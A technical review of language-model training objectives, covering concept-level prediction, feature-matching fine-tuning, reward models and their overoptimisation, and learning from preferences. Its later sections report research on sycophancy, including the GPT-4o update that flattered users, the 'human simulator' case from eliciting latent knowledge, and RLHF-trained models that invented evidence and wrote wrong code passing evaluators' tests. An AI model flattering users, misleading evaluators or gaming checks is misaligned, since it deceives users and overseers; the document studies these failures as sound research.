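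Codes could solve the averaging problem, because a model can give two codes 50% probability each. But Liu and colleagues apply squared error to the weighted sum of the codes, and half of $(1,0)$ plus half of $(-1,0)$ is $(0,0)$ again. A cross-entropy loss on the codes would reward the model for predicting both alternatives instead of their average.

The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They compared ConceptLM with models including ContextLM, which has similar concept layers but no explicit loss for predicting concepts, and an ordinary model with extra layers to match ConceptLM's size. The table gives the average accuracy on nine tasks for models based on GPT-2.

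| Size of the original model | Original | Ordinary, same size as ConceptLM | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 40.6% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| 774 million | 42.8% | 42.8% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 45.1% |

ConceptLM beat ordinary models of the same size, but at the two larger sizes ContextLM already had nearly all of that advantage. The gain seems to come mainly from the concept layers and only slightly from the concept loss. An experiment with a smaller model supports this. Liu and colleagues trained the same design once on the next-token loss alone and once on all three losses. Average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.3%, while perplexity on ordinary web text was 12.64 both times. Adding the concept loss without the codebook loss gave 39.5%, so it did not help by itself.

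They also added concept layers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.5% for the original model after the same further training. Training took 11% less time than for an ordinary model with the same number of layers, because the concept layers process only one position for every four tokens.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scales this design to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens. Each concept combines entries from 32 codebooks of 128 entries each, which allows about $10^{67}$ combinations. The model reached the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data, after 51% of the tokens. After the first stage of training, it averaged 49.0% on the team's tests, compared with 46.6% for OLMo. On GSM8K,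 a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 45.3% and OLMo scored 39.3%.

After a second stage of training on more selective data, the new model's average lead over OLMo shrank to 0.6 points (57.6% against 57.0%), and it fell behind on the programming test HumanEval (45.6% against 49.3%). It also has about a quarter more parameters than OLMo. When the team trained an ordinary model of 8.9 billion parameters on the first 200 billion tokens, the concept model came close to its loss but did not beat it. The concept model used 85% as much computation, so the method's demonstrated advantage is efficiency. In the same comparison, the concept layers, some new connections between layers, and the concept loss each lowered the training loss, so the concept loss helps at this scale, though only as an addition to the next-token loss.

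These units are only loosely "concepts". Each averages four tokens, so if every word in "the dog bit the man" is one token, the first concept covers "the dog bit the" and the next begins with "man". The training doesn't require two wordings of the same thought to have the same codes. Four-token averages may help a model look ahead, but that doesn't mean it treats synonyms as equivalent.

### Where the target vectors come from

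| System | Source of the target | Next-token loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| T-JEPA | Slowly updated copy of its own encoder | No |
| Large Concept Model | Frozen SONAR encoder | Not in the concept model |
| LLM-JEPA and ER-JEPA | The language model's vector for the paired text | Yes |
| ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview | Averages of the model's own token vectors | Yes |

The source limits what the loss can teach. Let $h$ be a frozen target encoder, and suppose that it gives two continuations $y$ and $y'$ the same vector. Then for any prediction $\hat z$,

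$$\lVert \hat z - h(y)\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z - h(y')\rVert^2,$$

so the loss is the same whichever of the two the text contains. If $h$ comes from a next-token model, the new objective can pass on only the distinctions that next-token training taught it. The same limit applies to energy-based fine-tuning, which scores whole answers by features from a language model. A small model may still gain a lot from a large model's vectors, as the speech models did from Llama 2's, but then the credit belongs partly to next-token training.

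Updating the encoder during training loosens the limit, because the encoder can then learn new distinctions. In ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview, however, much of this learning comes from the next-token loss. In LLM-JEPA, the new information comes from pairs of descriptions and patterns that somebody matched. The latent loss uses each match to bring the two vectors together.

SONAR's origin is more relevant to the four-step argument. Its developers trained an encoder and a decoder to translate between languages and restore damaged sentences, and added a squared-error loss on the vectors. Translation training ordinarily scores the decoder on how well it predicts the words of a reference translation, so SONAR depends on token prediction too. But a translation also records a person's judgement that two sentences mean the same thing, which text in a single language rarely records so explicitly.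 The Large Concept Model's training target therefore includes some human judgement about meaning, though the model never learns to predict how people respond.

None of these systems takes its target from a model trained on human ratings, choices or brain activity, as the third step of the argument proposes. Barrault and colleagues' model could, because they designed it to work with any sentence embedding that has an encoder and a decoder. A researcher could fine-tune SONAR on people's similarity ratings, adapt the decoder, and train one concept model on the original vectors and another on the new ones. Training a third on vectors from a copy of SONAR fine-tuned on shuffled ratings would show whether the content of the ratings mattered.

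### "She agreed" and "she did not agree"

A latent loss penalizes a prediction only slightly if its vector is close to the target vector, so the loss's usefulness depends on whether sentences with close vectors mean nearly the same thing. "She agreed" and "she did not agree" have the same subject and topic and occur in similar texts. Suppose an encoder gives them a cosine similarity of 0.9, and gives "she agreed" and "she gave her consent" a similarity of 0.8. If the target is "she agreed", a model that predicts the opposite has a cosine loss of 0.1, while a model that predicts the paraphrase has a loss of 0.2. A model that cannot determine whether she agreed can predict a vector midway between "she agreed" and "she did not agree", and its loss is about 0.025 whichever is correct.

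Training does not have to produce a space where sentences with opposite meanings are close together, but the latent loss alone does not prevent it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social-JEPA*, a study of image models, that if a JEPA model predicts perfectly, any invertible linear change to its vectors leaves the loss at zero, provided the predictor changes to match. Suppose a vector's first coordinate represents the topic and its second represents whether she agreed. "She agreed" is at $(1,1)$ and "she did not agree" is at $(1,-1)$, with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinate by ten moves them to $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$, with a cosine of 0.98. The vectors still contain the same information, and a perfect model still has a loss of zero, but the distance between the sentences no longer reflects their difference in meaning.

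When prediction is imperfect, the compressed version has a lower loss. If the context doesn't settle whether she agreed, the squared error from that uncertainty is 1 in the original space and 0.01 in the compressed one. This pressure to compress unpredictable details is often useful for images, where they include the exact position of every leaf on a tree. In text, the unpredictable part may be what the reader wants to find out. A reader who knows that she received an offer reads on to learn whether she agreed, but an encoder that leaves this out makes its targets easier to predict.

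A frozen encoder is not subject to this pressure while the concept model trains. SONAR's decoder also has to recover each sentence from its vector, so it can reproduce both sentences only if their vectors differ. But vectors that differ enough for the decoder could still be very close compared with those of other pairs. Keeping the next-token loss is a stronger safeguard, since a model that represents "agreed" and "did not agree" too similarly will predict the following text badly. In LLM-JEPA, the latent term only pulls matching texts together, so keeping opposites apart depends mostly on the next-token term.

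*Semantic Step Prediction* (Yuan, 2026) offers some evidence that a predicted vector inside a language model can be close to the real one without having the same content. Yuan used the vectors of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters at successive steps of a mathematical solution to estimate the vector at the next step. Before any fine-tuning, the estimate was closer to the correct step's vector than to that of any other step considered in 70% of cases, but it led to the same most probable next token as the real vector in only 19%. After training with an extra loss that makes the vectors of successive steps lie on a nearly straight path, these figures rose to 92% and 93%.

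So training can make closeness and predicted words agree, at least over one step. But the straightness of the path did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Dropping the next-token loss lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 73.0% to 69.3%, barely above the model's 68.8% before fine-tuning. This was a small course project about reasoning steps, so it provides little evidence about negation in ordinary text.

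A more direct test would use pairs of short stories that differ in one sentence. For example, a man asks a woman to sign a contract, and she either nods or shakes her head. The researcher would check whether the predicted vector is closer to the vector for "she agreed" when she nods and to the one for "she did not agree" when she shakes her head. To test an ordinary next-token model of the same size, the researcher could compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. If only the next-token model passes, the researcher could check whether the encoder separates the two sentences clearly, to find out whether the problem is in the target or the predictor.

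## Scoring whole answers by features or by predicted human approval

Latent prediction, like next-token training, usually scores a model on text that somebody else wrote. A developer can instead score whole answers that the model writes itself, so that it learns from its own output, including its mistakes. The score could come from a frozen language model whose features supposedly capture meaning, or from a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer.

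### Learning from sampled answers

To strengthen the answers that score well, a training program needs to know how the average score changes with the model's parameters. It can't differentiate through a random choice of words, so it relies on an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

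Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $r$ its score. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, which we can estimate from a few samples. Suppose four answers score 3, 1, 1 and 1. A common method subtracts from each score the average of the other three, which leaves +2 for the best answer and −0.67 for each of the others. Training then raises the probability of the whole best answer, including any sentences that didn't contribute to its high score.

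The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\beta$, discourages the model from abandoning ordinary language while it chases a score. With this penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

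In best-of-$n$ selection, the developer draws $n$ answers from the language model without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers estimate the method's divergence from the starting model at $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers, so they can use it in place of reinforcement learning to save compute.

### Matching the features of a reference

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduce energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). A frozen copy of the starting model reads a context $c$ followed by a continuation $y$. Its activity at the last token, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, forms a feature vector $\phi(c,y)$. The loss compares the average features of the model's continuations with the average features of human ones:

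$$L_{\mathrm{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_c\,\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}[\phi(c,\hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(c,y)] \,\Big\rVert^2.$$

In latent prediction, a model that predicts one vector has to average the alternatives. EBFT avoids this problem because the model still produces words. If people continue a text in two equally common ways, with features $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, a model that writes each half the time has a loss of zero.

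Most contexts come with only one human continuation. Using its features in place of the human average adds a constant to the loss and leaves the gradient the same on average. Each of the $n$ sampled continuations then receives the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi_j\cdot\phi(c,y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}\phi_j\cdot\phi_{j'}.$$

The first term rewards similarity to the human text, and the other penalises similarity to the remaining samples. Suppose two wordings, A and B, have features of length one with a cosine similarity of $s$. People choose A with probability $p$ and the model with probability $q$. On average, A's reward exceeds B's by

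$$4(1-s)(p-q).$$

Training therefore favours A while the model uses it too rarely, and stops favouring it when the shares match. If both wordings have the same features, $s$ is 1 and training favours neither. A meaning-based objective should treat synonyms this way.

### Why the two losses share a minimum

A model that reproduces the human distribution exactly has a feature-matching loss of zero, so the minimum of the next-token loss is also a minimum of $L_{\mathrm{FM}}$. When the continuation is a single token and the features record which token it is, $L_{\mathrm{FM}}$ becomes the squared difference between the model's probabilities and people's, and both losses have the same unique minimum.

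With longer continuations, uniqueness requires features so rich that no two distributions give the same average feature vector. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their features come close. The features can't meet the condition exactly, because a vector of a few thousand numbers cannot distinguish every distribution over the more than $10^{40}$ possible strings of eight tokens. A model could therefore match the average features without matching the distribution of the text. Adding a small multiple of the next-token loss, as the researchers do in many runs, removes this ambiguity.

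The program draws four continuations from each of many points in a training text. Each continuation is only eight tokens long for code and four for translation, so training never uses whole answers. Feature matching still improved on continuations much longer than eight tokens.

### Results against other fine-tuning

Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the next-token loss, and with reinforcement learning on a checkable reward. The reward was whether the code passed all its unit tests for programming questions, and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, for translation. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters for code and a Llama model with 1 billion for translation. For each method, the table shows the best run that started directly from the base model.

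| Training | Programming questions solved | Next-token loss on new question data | Problems solved after training on raw code | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 | 47.3% | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 0.289 | 50.4% | 0.717 |
| Checkable reward | 53.5% | 0.774 | not applicable | 0.697 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 0.207 | 54.8% | 0.725 |

EBFT roughly matched reinforcement learning on programming questions without running any tests. It also works on raw code, which has no tests. After training on Python, it did better than the base model in eight other programming languages (52.4% against 50.6%), while supervised fine-tuning did worse (46.5%).

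EBFT also beat supervised fine-tuning on next-token loss, which is surprising because supervised fine-tuning trains directly on that loss. The best run mixed in some next-token loss, but a run on feature matching alone still reached about 0.25. Jelassi and colleagues explain that their version of the loss approximates next-token loss over whole sequences when the model is already close to the data. Alternatively, supervised fine-tuning may have overfitted or used poor settings.

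The comparison did not give each method the same amount of computation. One pass over the programming questions took half an hour with supervised fine-tuning and about 36 hours with EBFT, whose code the researchers had not yet optimised. They also ran reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, which probably contributed to its high next-token loss. Starting reinforcement learning from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning halved that loss, to 0.389.

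### Whether the features capture meaning

Replacing the frozen network's learned weights with random numbers only modestly reduced EBFT's performance on programming. A random network has learned nothing about what code or sentences mean, although its activity still depends on which tokens it has read. The fourth step of the argument requires the gain to disappear when experimenters scramble the target's content, but most of the gain apparently remained. Replacing the network with a 7-billion-parameter one didn't help either, though a larger model should represent meaning better.

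A step called whitening mattered more. It rescales the features so that no direction dominates, and the program computes the rescaling from the model's own four samples. Four vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and a derivation in the paper's appendix implies that whitening makes such vectors exactly perpendicular, however similar they were before.

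Suppose the human text is "she agreed", one sample is also "she agreed", and another is "she said yes", which has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "she agreed". For similarity to the human text, the paraphrase gets 90% as much credit as the exact match without whitening, and none with whitening. If no sample matches exactly, the paraphrase can still score highest, so the features still help rank samples. But with whitening, two paraphrases count as no more alike than two unrelated sentences, so the penalty for similar samples applies only to exact repetitions.

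The results on raw code also suggest that something other than shared meaning causes the improvement. EBFT and supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same feature-matching loss on new code (0.320 and 0.321), yet EBFT solved 4 percentage points more problems. Perhaps training on its own samples makes a model more reliable when it continues from them. Jelassi and colleagues show translations in which other models dropped a negation and EBFT kept it, but a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

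### How a reward model learns

A reward model can score answers for which no reference exists. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the usual formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

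Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem, and the reward model scores a flattering reply 2.0 and a candid one 1.0. These scores predict that 73% of people would prefer the flattering reply. The loss is 0.31 (−ln 0.73) if a rater prefers the flattering reply and 1.31 (−ln 0.27) if the rater prefers the candid one.

Like Centaur, a reward model is trained to predict people by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of their recorded choices. This is the most widely used human-predictive objective because the resulting scores can then train a language model. The third step of the argument requires a target that stays reliable while another model is trained to score well on it. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for reward models than for any other human-predictive target.

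### Why test accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of ordinary answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as an invented citation, that the reward model rates above everything else. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the trick can lower test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-10 selection picks an answer with the trick about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 selection picks one about 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 answers contains it.

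Random error causes a milder problem. If a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, because noise accounts for the other half. Selecting answers with higher scores still improves true quality, but by half as much as the scores rise. Quality falls when the highest scores go mostly to answers that the model overrates, as with the invented citations. Golan and colleagues exploited the same weakness in language models' probabilities when they searched for altered sentences.

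### The overoptimisation experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

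The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\ln d).$$

For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

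Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A drift penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, so it can limit the damage but doesn't correct the reward model. The researchers warn that these findings about the penalty may depend on their settings.

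Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements.

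More recent work asks how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit the data set on improvement by 38%, from 3.9$\sigma$ to 5.4$\sigma$. Allowing more divergence than the data support brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

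To test this, the researchers replaced the people with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best improvement, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support this exact curve.

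The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. But every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the reward models could succeed only by generalising. The good fit is therefore weak support for the explanation. Aouad and colleagues also used the large model's scores to find the best stopping point. A developer working with human raters would have to pay for that information.

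### Sycophancy

Overoptimisation exploits a reward model's errors about what people prefer, but even a perfectly accurate reward model can do harm if people prefer the wrong answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study answers that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that optimisation makes these answers more common exactly when the starting model's answers that agree with the user have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than those that correct the user, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

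Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 60% of comparisons. An accurate reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, the optimum for each penalty is as follows.

| Drift penalty $\beta$ | Share of answers that agree |
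|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

A slight preference among raters thus becomes near-total agreement, because training maximises the score rather than matching the proportion of raters who prefer each answer. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, a penalty of 0.2 would raise that to just 0.8%. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried.

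In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April, and the company began to withdraw it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the trial and released the update.

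The trial was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied on much the same information as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

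### What is true and what people would believe

A careful rater could notice sycophancy. The problem is harder when the model has information that the rater lacks. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this case in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" from the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal state may well register the theft. The developers train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where people know the answer. It could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the system itself represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

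The translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so their training loss is the same on those cases. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator fits those 20 better and has the lower loss. After the theft, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is there.

Training a model to predict people rewards the simulator by design, just as it rewards predicting any other common mistake. This does more harm when the predictions are used as a reward, because the language model then learns to produce whatever people will believe.

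Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human approval and truth diverge in ordinary training. They used reinforcement learning to train models with about 7 billion parameters. On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On a programming task, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

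| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The participants' comments showed how the models had misled them. On the reading task, the models selected or invented evidence and made subtly flawed arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the participants' own tests despite being wrong.

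These results don't show that the models represented the right answers internally. A small model can misinterpret a passage and still produce a persuasive argument for its wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the programs from their own experiment. The models may have had no internal record of the error, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing. People given more than a few minutes might also have caught more errors.

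### Better data and repeated retraining

Collecting more comparisons reduces a reward model's random errors, though slowly if Aouad and colleagues are right, but it doesn't correct for a preference that most raters share. In the example where 60% of raters prefer agreement, a million comparisons would only make the reward model's estimate of that preference more precise.

More careful raters should help, but they may not be enough. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the verdicts behind the reward in the first row of the table came from people who had no time limit, and the trained model still became much better at passing off wrong answers as correct. Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Someone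 still has to determine which beliefs are false, and that information has to come from outside the preference data.

Developers can also alternate between optimising the language model and retraining the reward model on people's comparisons of its new answers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this roughly every week in work published in 2022. The method is well suited to correcting errors that people can see. In the earlier example, invented citations were too rare for most raters to encounter, but after best-of-1,000 selection they appear in 63% of answers. Raters who check citations will reject the invented ones, and the next reward model will learn to do the same, but each round of retraining will reinforce the mistake if raters don't check.

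### Checkable rewards

The result of a unit test or a proof checker doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward based on such a check favours bad answers, the developers have specified it wrongly and can write a better check.

They still have to notice the problem. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also a mechanical check, which ran the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose it to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its results correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The model learned to pass the two tests without writing correct programs more often. A wrong program would have been much less likely to pass the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

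Most language has no such test. For example, nobody can mechanically check whether an apology is sincere or a summary is fair. Success with checkable rewards would also lend little support to the four-step argument, because the training target comes from neither predictions about people nor a representation of meaning.

### Preferences during pretraining

Developers can also use human preferences during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested several ways to do this on models with 124 million parameters. The most successful was conditional training. A program scores every sentence of the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score exceeds a threshold. The model then trains on the marked text with the ordinary next-token loss. When generating text with the trained model, the developer starts the prompt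 with the "good" marker.

The researchers tried conditional training on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. Only the score for offensive language came from a model of human judgements. Conditional training lowered the average offensiveness score of the model's own text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Using the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training was less effective. The researchers suggest that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it unlearns bad behaviour, but say they have no strong evidence for this. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, conditional training did about as well as ordinary pretraining.

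The researchers compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, which they expect to need less data to produce a usable assistant. They also measured success mainly with the scores they had used in training, so the tenfold improvement may partly reflect text that the classifier wrongly accepts.

Conditional training does put a limit on how far a mistaken score can distort the model. If the model learns the marked text perfectly, the probability of a sentence $y$ after the "good" marker is

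$$p(y\mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)}{P(\text{good})} \le \frac{p(y)}{P(\text{good})}.$$

If 95% of sentences earn the "good" marker, even an excellent sentence can become at most about 5% more common than it was in the original text, so this version can remove bad text but can't make rare good answers common. If only the best 1% of sentences earned the marker, they could become up to a hundred times as common, but so could any sentence wrongly scored as one of the best. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, since the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ keeps growing with the score.
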